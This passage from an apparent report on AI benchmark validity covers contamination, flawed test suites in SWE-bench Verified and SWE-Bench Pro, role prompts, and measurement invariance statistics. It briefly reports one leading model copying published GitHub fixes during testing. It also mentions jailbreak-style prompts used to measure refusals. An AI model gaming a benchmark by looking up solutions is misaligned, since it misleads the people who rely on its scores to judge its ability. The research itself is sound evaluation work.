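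Refreshing the questions did not prevent saturation either. LiveBench had a saturation index of 0.99, although the best models scored only about 79 percent on it. LiveCodeBench, a refreshed coding benchmark, had an index of 0.77. Larger benchmarks and those written by experts tended to be less saturated, though the expert-written ones also differed in age from the others.

### Rewriting old items

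Rewriting an existing benchmark takes less work than writing a new one. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways to rewrite one, from adding typing errors to having a language model write new questions on the same topics. They took ten models that had passed three contamination checks, including Min-K% Prob and the order test, and contaminated them by training them on the original items of five benchmarks.

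They judged each method by two measures. Fidelity is the share of items on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after rewriting. Fidelity can be low even when average accuracy stays the same, because the model may solve different items. Resistance is the share of rewritten items on which a model gets the same result before and after it trains on the originals.

The table shows average results on MMLU after mild contamination, in which the models saw the test items once, mixed with 20,000 other examples.

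| Change to the items | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Options in a new order | 0.814 | 0.891 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions testing recall on the same topic | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Small changes to test items barely improved their resistance to contamination. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve an item's meaning did significantly better than unchanged items on every one of the five benchmarks. Translating the items into Chinese, for instance, raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 on a test about invented people and events but made no difference on GSM8K.

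Having a language model write new questions worked better against memorization, but it changed the test. One chemistry item required only the products of reacting HCl with NaOH, while the new version required a comparison with other neutralization reactions. The model also wrote the answers, and some were wrong. Methods meant to preserve a question's meaning could fail too. One changed "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer incorrect.

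Some loss of fidelity must come from models' unstable answers rather than from worse questions. Reordering the answer options cannot change what an MMLU question tests, yet clean models got a different result on 19 percent of the items. Item-by-item matching is also stricter than necessary for someone who only wants an average score. They could use new questions of the same kind and difficulty, but people would need to check them, which removes much of the saving.

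### Publishing a test without its text

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates and stores lists of numbers for each token. To write an answer, it needs only these stored numbers and one more list for the last token. Ordinary training requires the tokens themselves. Benchmark makers could therefore publish the numbers instead of the questions, with the answers in plain text.

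The stored numbers work only in the model that produced them. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose preparing each benchmark with a few widely used models, then translating the numbers mathematically for use in others. They cite evidence that different models represent text in similar ways. But an imperfect translation would lower a model's score just as a lack of ability would, so testers would first have to show that translated questions give the same results as the originals.

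Storage would be manageable, since Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that MMLU would take up about 3.7 gigabytes after compression. Tasks in which an agent takes many steps would need a different format. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct a text from the stored numbers, mainly with older model designs. Adding noise could make this harder.

Two other weaknesses seem more serious. Models often restate a question while solving it, so their written answers could reveal the text. A developer could also load the stored numbers, leave them fixed and train a model to produce the published answers from them. The proposal would still stop accidental leaks through web pages, which is an advantage over plain text. But as with a private test, outsiders couldn't check most of the questions, because the makers would publish only a sample in readable form.

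## Two coding benchmarks examined: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination because its problems and solutions were public on GitHub before they became a test. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

One item comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. According to the bug report, Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. The model gets this report and Django's code from before the fix. Its change must pass tests it cannot see, including some that check whether the rest of Django still works. The original developers changed a single symbol in each of two patterns for valid usernames, but a model may solve the problem another way if all the tests pass.

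### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on February 23, 2026, describes an audit of 138 items that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 items (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description did not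 mention. The other seven had various flaws.

An item from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first kind of flaw. The task is to add type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds, to Pylint's diagrams. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function the original developers wrote as part of their fix, but the task description doesn't mention that name. If a model names its function `read_annotation` instead, the tests crash before they can check the diagrams.

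An item from SymPy, a mathematics library, is an example of the second kind. The original developers fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests check all three. The description mentions only one, so models often fixed that bug correctly but still failed the item.

### Fixes recalled from training

Despite such flaws, GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, also from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly request. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A programmer who knows Django well might also remember this, so this example alone does not show that the model had seen the fix.

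To look for stronger evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every item for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5 could see the original fix and the tests, so another model checked the most suspicious conversations to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

Gemini 3 Flash provided the clearest evidence. Given only the ID of the username item, it described the bug and wrote the fix, including the correct line numbers. Given part of a one-sentence description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two lines that another Django fix had added, though it put them too early in the function. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the fix had deleted those lines, so the model could have learned them from an older copy of Astropy. OpenAI did not report how many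 items each model could recall, so these examples do not show how much contamination raised anyone's score.

Contamination helps a model more when the tests are flawed. On a sound item, a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage, but a model that works out its own fix can also pass. On the Pylint item, the second model will probably fail, while the first can reproduce the required function name, `get_annotation`. Once models can solve nearly all the sound items, differences between their scores may depend mostly on what they have memorized.

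Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a model that passes a flawed item might have guessed the missing detail or inferred it from the surrounding code, rather than remembered it. They suggest asking models for these details with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times.

### A ceiling near 84 percent

The 82 flawed items make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved the other 418 but could never guess a hidden requirement would score 83.6 percent. In February 2026 the best score was 80.9 percent, or about 404 items, up from 74.9 percent six months earlier. A model that could never guess a hidden requirement could have solved at most 14 more items than that.

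Scores soon passed this ceiling. In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 93.9 percent over five trials. Even if it solved all 418 sound items every time, it would still have had to pass about 51 of the 82 flawed ones to reach that score.

Models could score above the ceiling, because OpenAI called the flawed items "extremely difficult or impossible," and some may have been difficult but solvable. The ceiling is also based on an audit of items that o3 had trouble with. The other 362 could contain overly strict tests too, though o3 was able to pass them.

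Aggarwal and Hu later used two language models to check all 500 items, comparing each description with its tests to assess whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. In a trial on items that people had already assessed, the two models flagged 89 percent of those with overly strict tests and only 4 percent of the fair ones. On the full benchmark, they flagged 117 items, or 23 percent. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged items and 88 percent of the others. Overly strict tests therefore seem to make an item much harder but not impossible, so 84 percent is best read as the approximate score above which gains are hard to interpret.

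To check whether the tests had rejected correct work, the researchers had a model loosen the unstated requirements in the tests for the flagged items. When they rescored 2,186 failed fixes, 61 percent passed. Loosening a test also lets some incorrect fixes pass, so the researchers did the same for 79 unflagged items, where 29 percent of the failed fixes passed. The difference is good evidence that the original tests had rejected many correct fixes. Counting all the newly passing fixes would add 33 to 60 items to each system's total and change the rank of 28 of the 30 systems. These are upper limits, because some of those fixes are probably wrong.

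### The switch to SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The public part has 731 items from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Solutions often span several files, and each item comes with written requirements and a list of the names that new code should use. OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

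OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after less than five months, on July 9, 2026 (date from *Double Standard?!*, 2026, on the Chinese news site Sina, 新浪网). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the public items had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 items as possibly broken. Researchers working with AI agents confirmed faults in 200 of them, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each item, found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30 percent of the items are broken.

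In one of the broken items, the model has to write code that formats a table of contents. The instructions show lines that begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly fails.

### How a model can pass a broken item

If the engineers were right, only 482 of the 731 items were sound. A pass rate of 80.3 percent means 587 passes, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken items. The agent-assisted review counted only 200 broken items, which lowers the minimum to 56.

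One reason is that an item also counted as broken if its tests were too easy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an item that asks for a cache, a store of data kept for reuse. The tests check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything can pass.

Weak tests cannot explain all the passes. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 items), and the agent-assisted review in 4.1 percent (about 30). Even if the best model passed all of these items, at least 36 of its passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the review's, came from items with other main faults. In those cases the model may have guessed or inferred what the tests required, or remembered the original fix.

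A model may also have looked up the fix during the test. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those items.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often passing solutions are wrong. They had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt every item in both benchmarks twice. An AI agent then examined each passing solution and wrote new tests for requirements the solution might have missed. The researchers kept a test only if the original developers' fix passed it, and a second agent removed any test for behaviour that the item's description did not require.

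| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Failed a new test | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% | 36.4% |

The result for SWE-bench Verified fits earlier research. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8 percent of passing solutions were wrong. The much higher figure for SWE-Bench Pro has no such support and depends more on the agents' judgment of what each description required.

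Both benchmarks therefore fail some correct solutions and pass some incorrect ones. These errors partly cancel out in the total, so a score can look plausible even when many individual results are wrong.

### What the audits could miss

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to items that o3 often failed, where overly strict tests are likely to be concentrated. The audit excluded items that o3 always passed, even if their tests accepted bad code. The second audit first covered the whole public benchmark, but people closely examined only the 286 items flagged in that search. Yao and colleagues covered some of this gap by starting from solutions that had passed.

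OpenAI also competes with the companies whose models these benchmarks rank. In a headline, Sina accused OpenAI of a double standard for rejecting SWE-Bench Pro just after a rival model, Grok 4.5, had overtaken it. The timing may be a reason to question OpenAI's motives, but other researchers found the same faults. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35 percent of the public items for overly strict tests alone.

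In October 2026, Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, released a version of the company's benchmark with 391 of the 731 items repaired and 89 removed, even though the company had an interest in defending the original. More than 200 of the repairs changed only the grading files, in many cases to stop the software from running unrelated tests, so not all 480 items were broken in OpenAI's sense. But 141 of the repaired or removed items had tests that relied on something the instructions did not state.

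Where the instructions left something out, the team added it and kept the tests as they were. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original item nor its solution, then had to solve the item from the new text. One item asks for code that lists the applications on a Mac. The test requires the name "Sample," but the original instructions led models to answer "Sample.app." No system had solved the item before the repair, and all five systems tested afterward did. The earlier failures were therefore poor evidence about the systems' programming ability. They also suggest that the models had not memorized the item's solution, or at least did not use it.

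With web access blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining items. The repairs removed most of the artificial ceiling on scores, but the benchmark can now barely distinguish the best models. Dan and colleagues also note that blocking the web does not rule out memorization, because the original fixes are older than the models.

### Publishing an audit trail

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposed in November that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Each score would come with a record of how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which hidden requirements the tests assume, what was done to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for that part.

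A second score, counting only the sound items, could separate two models that tie on the full benchmark. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, for a score of 80 percent. The first model's 400 passes are all among the 418 sound items, while the second model passes 350 sound items and 50 flawed ones. On the second score, the first model would get 96 percent and the second 84 percent.

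Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate such scores from its audits because, as Ganhotra points out, the company did not publish its verdict on each item. This has already made it harder for other researchers to remove broken items. *One to More, More to One* (2026) produced a cleaner version of SWE-Bench Pro by removing only items with published evidence against them. It removed 113, but only one on the basis of OpenAI's audit, although that audit had found at least 200 broken items.

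Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1 percent on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what the benchmark contained or how it was checked.

An audit trail could cause contamination. A public list of hidden requirements would include names like `get_annotation`, which later models could learn in training. Publishing only each item's ID and type of fault would reveal much less and still be enough to calculate the second score.

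## Role-play prompts in tests of ability

A model's benchmark score can depend on the role the prompt assigns it, even if every item is sound and none has leaked. Many people begin their requests with a line such as "You are an expert in math," hoping for better answers. Testers need to know how much such a line changes a score and how to interpret the changed score.

### Kinds of role

An expert role has the knowledge that the item requires. An unrelated role has a name, hobby or profession unrelated to the item. A demographic role specifies an age, sex, ethnic group or level of education, and a character role names a particular person, real or fictional. The table shows three of these four kinds of role with the MMLU item about how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100.

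| Kind of role | Text before the item | Answer to expect from a model that can solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | You are an expert in math. | 76 |
| Unrelated | Your favorite color is green. | 76 |
| Demographic | You are a kindergartener. | 76, or a mistake that suits a small child |

A role could change the answer in several ways. Models learn by predicting text, and mathematicians write more correct mathematics than most people, so the expert role might lead a model to imitate better sources. Even an irrelevant detail, such as a favorite color, can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. A model playing a kindergartener may also answer incorrectly because the role seems to require it.

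### Roles and questions with one right answer

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with nine open models. The roles ranged from lawyer and software engineer to mother and boss. Some prompts told the model that it was a lawyer, and others that it was talking to one. Compared with the question alone, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it. Accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher with roles that matched the subject of the question than with roles that did not.

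Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, first set out what roles ought to do, and then tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks. They used three measures:

- expert advantage = accuracy with an expert role − accuracy with no role
- robustness = the lowest value of (accuracy with an irrelevant role − accuracy with no role)
- fidelity = Kendall's tau between the expected and observed order of the roles

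Expert advantage should never be negative, since telling a model that it is an expert should not make it perform worse. Robustness should be zero. Fidelity should be positive, so that a model scores higher when its role has a graduate education, for example, than when its role has only a primary school education.

Prompting a model to act as an expert improved its performance or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But when prompted to act as a narrow specialist, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22 percent of tasks and better on only half as many.

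Irrelevant details, which were twelve names and six favorite colors, lowered accuracy more, by almost 30 points in the worst case. The robustness score is based only on the worst name or color, so chance alone will make it look somewhat bad. But the drop was also significant when all the names and colors were analyzed together, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Fidelity to the assigned role was weak. Each step up in the role's education raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points, so a model told it was uneducated answered nearly as well as one told it had been to college.

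Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles did more harm. In their main comparison, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6 percent to 68.0 with a role of about five tokens ("You are a mathematician") and to 66.3 with a description of about 150 tokens. They also measured how often models refused harmful requests, using a "safety monitor" role. The table gives their results for five models, in percent.

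| Model | MMLU, default prompt | MMLU, expert role | Refusals, default prompt | Refusals, safety role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 60.3 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 52.9 | 62.0 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On social science questions, where its role was a very helpful assistant rather than a social scientist, Llama's score fell from 77.3 to 21.8 percent. This is below the 25 percent expected from a model that knew nothing and guessed, so the role probably disturbed how Llama chose among the option letters rather than reducing its knowledge.

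Default instructions can also assign a role or affect the score. Qwen's default instructions call it a helpful assistant, and removing Llama's lowered its MMLU accuracy to 64.0 percent. A tester who reports a score "without a role" should therefore state whether the default instructions were used.

### Why the effect depends on the task

Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect of a role depends on when the model learned the skill being tested. Models learn facts in pre-training. They learn tone, format and when to refuse in later training, which teaches them to follow instructions. A role is also an instruction, so it may strengthen what the model learned in later training and interfere with its recall of facts.

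The refusals fit this explanation. On one set of 79 prompts designed to get around safety training, the safety role raised refusals from 42 (53.2 percent) to 56 (70.9 percent). The two R1 models, which had lost their safety training when developers retrained them on reasoning examples, hardly ever refused with or without the role.

The evidence from written answers is weaker. On MT-Bench, where another model grades conversations from 1 to 10, long expert roles raised the average grade by 0.65 for extracting data from text and lowered it by 0.65 for coding. They raised the grade for reasoning by 0.40 but lowered it for math by 0.10, although both require logical steps. Each category has only ten questions, so chance could account for some of these differences.

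The testing method also matters. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option letters, while Luz de Araujo and colleagues let the models write a reply and extracted the answer from it. A long role description may do more harm when the model has to choose a letter immediately. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports accuracy gains of 12 to 44 percent across 20 models and seven benchmarks when prompts combined a role with an instruction to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning often improves accuracy by itself, so these gains do not show how much the role contributed.

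Demographic roles had little effect in a task that depends more on judgment. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), models labeled hate speech while playing people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. Even the best role changed performance only slightly. For example, one model's accuracy rose from 75.2 percent without a role to 76.7 percent with one.

The effects of roles are clearer on open-ended questions. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in four ways: with no role, with a general expert role, with a role that software picked from a list of 38 by its similarity to the question, and with a role that a second model picked from the software's shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

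The average grades were almost the same, from 4.35 to 4.39, and answers written without a role scored slightly higher than the rest. Compared with using no role, the roles picked by the second model raised the grade for expert depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the grade for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. These roles did better on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, and worse on requests for an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. A patient may want a cardiologist's extra caution, but someone trying to understand inflation may find the jargon confusing. Selecting the role more carefully helped a little but did not remove this tradeoff.

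Newer models show a similar tradeoff. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, compared real user requests that assigned the model a role with versions rewritten to omit it. They added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. All eight models met every constraint on a smaller share of prompts when the role was included. The drop was 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama-3.3-70B.

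Software measured these losses by checking the constraints, whereas the grades for expert depth depend on a grader's judgment. Depth grades rose by about 8 points out of 100 for GPT-5.4 and by 18 to 20 for four Qwen models, but did not rise for Claude. The main grader was also a Qwen model and might have been biased toward Qwen models, though graders from three other companies also found an overall gain in depth. An expert role can therefore improve a medical guideline in a doctor's judgment and still lower the model's score on a test of following instructions.

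### Choosing the best role after the test

A benchmark score measures how a model performs with a particular prompt. If a tester tries many roles and reports only the highest score, that score is likely to be too high.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated an extreme version of this by counting a question as correct if the model had answered it correctly under any role. This raised accuracy significantly, but only someone who already knew the answers could have picked the right role for each question. When they trained software to choose a role from the question alone, it did little better than picking at random, and for the largest Qwen model it did worse.

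Choosing the best role for each question after seeing which answers were right can make guessing look like knowledge. A model that guesses on four-option questions gets 25 percent right. If it guesses independently under each of ten roles, at least one guess will be right on 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 percent, of the questions. Real models give far more similar answers across roles, so their scores are inflated less, but for the same reason.

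Choosing one role for the whole benchmark is less harmful, but it can still inflate the score. Suppose 20 roles have no real effect, but each moves the score up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.9 points above the model's usual score. A company that searched for the best role for its own model, but tested a rival's model with no role, could report this gain as a lead. Testers can avoid the problem by choosing the role on one set of items and reporting the score on another.

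### Best and typical performance

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, what they do day to day. A job interview mostly reveals maximum performance, although an employer also cares about typical performance. For a language model, a prompt that brings out its best answers is the equivalent of trying hard.

A model's highest score across prompts and its average score are both worth measuring. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, tests each model with several prompts and reports both scores. *The language of prompting* (2023) warned against comparing models on a single fixed prompt or reporting only the best case, because a prompt that works well for one dataset or model often works poorly for another.

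| Prompting policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No added role, default instructions | How well does the model do when people simply ask? |
| The same role for every model | Which model is better with this role? |
| Average over roles chosen in advance | How well does the model do when users choose different roles? |
| Best role on practice items, scored on new items | How well can a user who tunes the prompt expect to do? |
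| Best role on the test items themselves | What was the highest score in this particular search? |

A company buying a model for employees who will type plain questions needs to know the model's typical score. Someone checking whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs a score closer to the maximum, because an attacker can try many prompts and a low score with a single prompt would be falsely reassuring.

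### Wrong answers given in character

Some roles should lower a model's score if the model plays them well. *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) tested three small reasoning models on 1,568 exam questions, from elementary school to the British A-level, and asked them to play roles ranging from a kindergartener to a university teacher. Simply naming the role changed each model's average accuracy by less than one point, and the models could still solve calculus problems while sounding like children.

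The researchers then told the models to reply "idk" to any question beyond the role's ability, and counted that reply as wrong. Accuracy on questions too advanced for the role fell from 84 to 37 percent for Gemma and from 90 to 43 percent for Qwen, but only from 81 to 80 percent for OLMo. Gemma and Qwen followed the instruction more often than OLMo did. Their parameters had not changed, so they were as able as before, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that OLMo knew more.

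A stronger intervention gave the models detailed limits and began their replies with a reminder of the role. This lowered OLMo's accuracy on questions too advanced for the role to 25 percent. But it also lowered accuracy on questions the role should have been able to answer, from 88 to 51 percent, so OLMo still did not imitate a student realistically.

These experiments show what a model answers in character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, also looked for signs of what the model represents as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model play ten historical figures and five generic people from the past. For each role, they wrote statements now known to be false, some that the person would have believed and others that the person would have rejected. For Darwin, the first group includes the claim that light travels through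 an invisible substance called the aether, and the second includes the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it processes a statement, and trained it on 800 true and 800 false statements. With a role-play prompt, Llama answered questions about its identity in character every time. The probe still scored the false beliefs of the person Llama was playing close to the other false statements. The role moved the scores of these beliefs slightly toward "true" relative to the other false statements, but not enough for the probe to classify them as true.

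In a second test, which did not rely on the probe, the researchers put one of the false beliefs into the model's reply and then objected that many experts disagreed. A version of Llama further trained on 300 answers in character defended only 14 percent of the person's false beliefs, compared with 65 percent of the true ones, so it was not just giving in to any objection. With only a role-play prompt, Llama defended the false beliefs even less often. In one exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues quote, the model stayed in character as Darwin while withdrawing the claim about the aether, writing, "I confess I am no physicist."

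The probe may partly detect how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true, so the agreement between the two tests matters. The conclusion also applies only to light role-play. After much more thorough character training, which changed the model's parameters, Llama defended 62 percent of the false beliefs, and the probe scored them as somewhat more true.

A wrong answer given under a role-play prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The tester can ask the same question again without the role, several times if the answers vary. If the model is then consistently right, the first answer showed how it played the character. The role's influence on answers is a fault in a test of knowledge, but it may be what a researcher wants when using personas as survey subjects.

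## Measurement equivalence: when the same score means the same thing

Leaked items and role-play prompts can distort a single model's score. Even without them, a comparison can be misleading if the test works differently for different groups of respondents. Suppose people average 3.0 on a five-point agreeableness questionnaire and language models average 3.5. We can't tell from the averages alone whether the models are more agreeable or just more inclined to choose high ratings.

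Measurement equivalence, which statisticians usually call measurement invariance, rules out the second explanation. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the construct, y for a particular level of it, and g for the respondent's group. F is the distribution of the answers, or how often respondents give each one. If 30 percent of people with an agreeableness of 2 choose "agree a little" on an item, 30 percent of models with an agreeableness of 2 must too.

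The groups may still differ in their level of the construct. If models really are more agreeable than people, an equivalent test will give them higher scores. Sühr and colleagues call equivalence a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations. If it fails, either the test is flawed or the construct itself is different in the two groups.

Since nobody can observe the construct ξ, testers assume a formula that connects it to the answers, estimate the formula's parameters in each group and check whether they match.

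### Three levels for rating scales

For an item with a rating scale, the usual formula is:

X = τ + λξ + ε

The intercept τ (tau) is the average answer of respondents whose trait level is 0. The loading λ (lambda) is how many points the answer rises for each unit of the trait. The last term, ε, is random error.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and ξ is 2 in two groups, but τ is 2 in the first group and 2.5 in the second. The first group's average answer is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.0, and the second group's is 2.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5. The groups have the same trait level, so the half-point difference comes entirely from τ. A translation that makes the statement sound milder could cause this, as could a habit of agreeing with everything.

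Researchers distinguish three levels of equivalence, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which trait | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings (λ) | Differences within each group, and how strongly the trait goes with other things |
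| Scalar | The intercepts (τ) | The groups' average trait levels |

If configural equivalence fails, the items don't group together in the same way in people and models. An item about being talkative might vary with the other extraversion items among people but with the agreeableness items among models. The sum of the extraversion items would then reflect a different mix of traits in each group.

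Metric equivalence means that a one-unit rise in the trait adds the same number of points to the answers in every group. If λ were 0.5 in one group and 0.25 in another, a rise of 2 in the trait would add one point to the first group's answers and only half a point to the second's. A questionnaire with metric but not scalar equivalence can show who in a group has more of the trait, but comparing two groups is like comparing readings from two bathroom scales that are each off by a different fixed amount.

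Even scalar equivalence is weaker than Meredith's definition, which also requires the random errors to have the same distribution. If one group answers more erratically, its scores are less reliable, but its average is still comparable.

### Items with right and wrong answers

A straight line does not suit items scored 0 or 1, because it would eventually predict a chance of success above 100 percent. Item response theory uses an S-shaped curve instead. The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model:

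P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the respondent has a 50 percent chance of success. If a translation raises an item's difficulty from 0 to 1, the chance for a respondent with an ability of 0 falls from 50 percent to 27 percent.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, for how sharply the item separates strong respondents from weak ones:

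P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

When b is 0 and a is 1, respondents with abilities of −1 and 1 have chances of 27 and 73 percent of answering correctly. Raising a to 2 changes those chances to 12 and 88 percent.

The three-parameter model adds c, the chance that even a very weak respondent gets the item right:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−a(θ − b))

For a question with four options, c might be 0.25. Guessing reduces the effect of a bad translation. With a at 1, the chance of a correct answer for the respondent in the translation example would fall from 62.5 to 45 percent, compared with a drop from 50 to 27 percent without guessing.

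An item shows differential item functioning when equally able respondents from different groups have different chances of getting it right. Truong and Koyejo point out that the groups in AI testing might be model families or types of training. In their example, proprietary models might do better on math items written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, than open models of the same mathematical ability because of their training data. This advantage biases the scores if the test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, but not if it is meant to measure the ability to edit mathematical papers.

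The difference is uniform when an item favors the same group at every level of ability, and non-uniform when the favored group changes with ability. Suppose an item's discrimination (a) is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, and its difficulty (b) is 0 in both. Strong respondents then have a 73 percent chance of answering correctly in the first group and 88 percent in the second, while weak respondents have a 27 percent chance in the first and 12 percent in the second. These differences could cancel out in an average over all respondents.

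Contamination can cause differential item functioning too. If an item leaked into the training data of one model family, models in that family will solve it more often than equally able models from other families.

### Comparing respondents with the same total score

One group may answer an item correctly more often because it is more able, so a gap in the percentage of correct answers is not enough to show that the item functions differently. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, the most widely used check, therefore compares only respondents with similar total scores. The table shows invented results on one item for two groups of 100 models.

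| Total score on the test | Group A, item correct | Group B, item correct |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| High | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| All | 65 of 100 | 35 of 100 |

Group A's overall success rate on the item is 30 percentage points higher than the other group's, but in both groups low scorers succeed 25 percent of the time and high scorers 75 percent. Group A leads only because it has more high scorers, so the item is fair.

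The procedure summarizes such a table with an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. For high scorers, the odds are 60/20 = 3 in group A and 15/5 = 3 in group B, so the ratio is 1. It is also 1 for low scorers, and the procedure combines the two into an overall ratio of 1. If group B's low scorers had solved the item 10 percent of the time and its high scorers 50 percent, the overall ratio would have been 3. In a worked example, Truong and Koyejo flag items with a ratio above 1.5 or below about 0.67.

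The combined ratio can miss non-uniform differences, since an advantage at one level may cancel a disadvantage at another. Logistic regression can detect them:

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃(θ × g)

In practice, the total score stands in for ability (θ), and g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If only β₂ differs from zero, the item favors one group at every ability level. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises.

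### Fitting a model with and without equal parameters

For rating scales, the standard method is confirmatory factor analysis. The tester specifies in advance which items measure which trait. Software then finds the loadings and intercepts that best reproduce the averages of the answers and the correlations between them. To test equivalence, the tester fits three versions of the model:

1. Every group has the same pattern of items and traits, but its own loadings and intercepts.
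2. The loadings must be equal across groups.
3. The loadings and the intercepts must be equal across groups.

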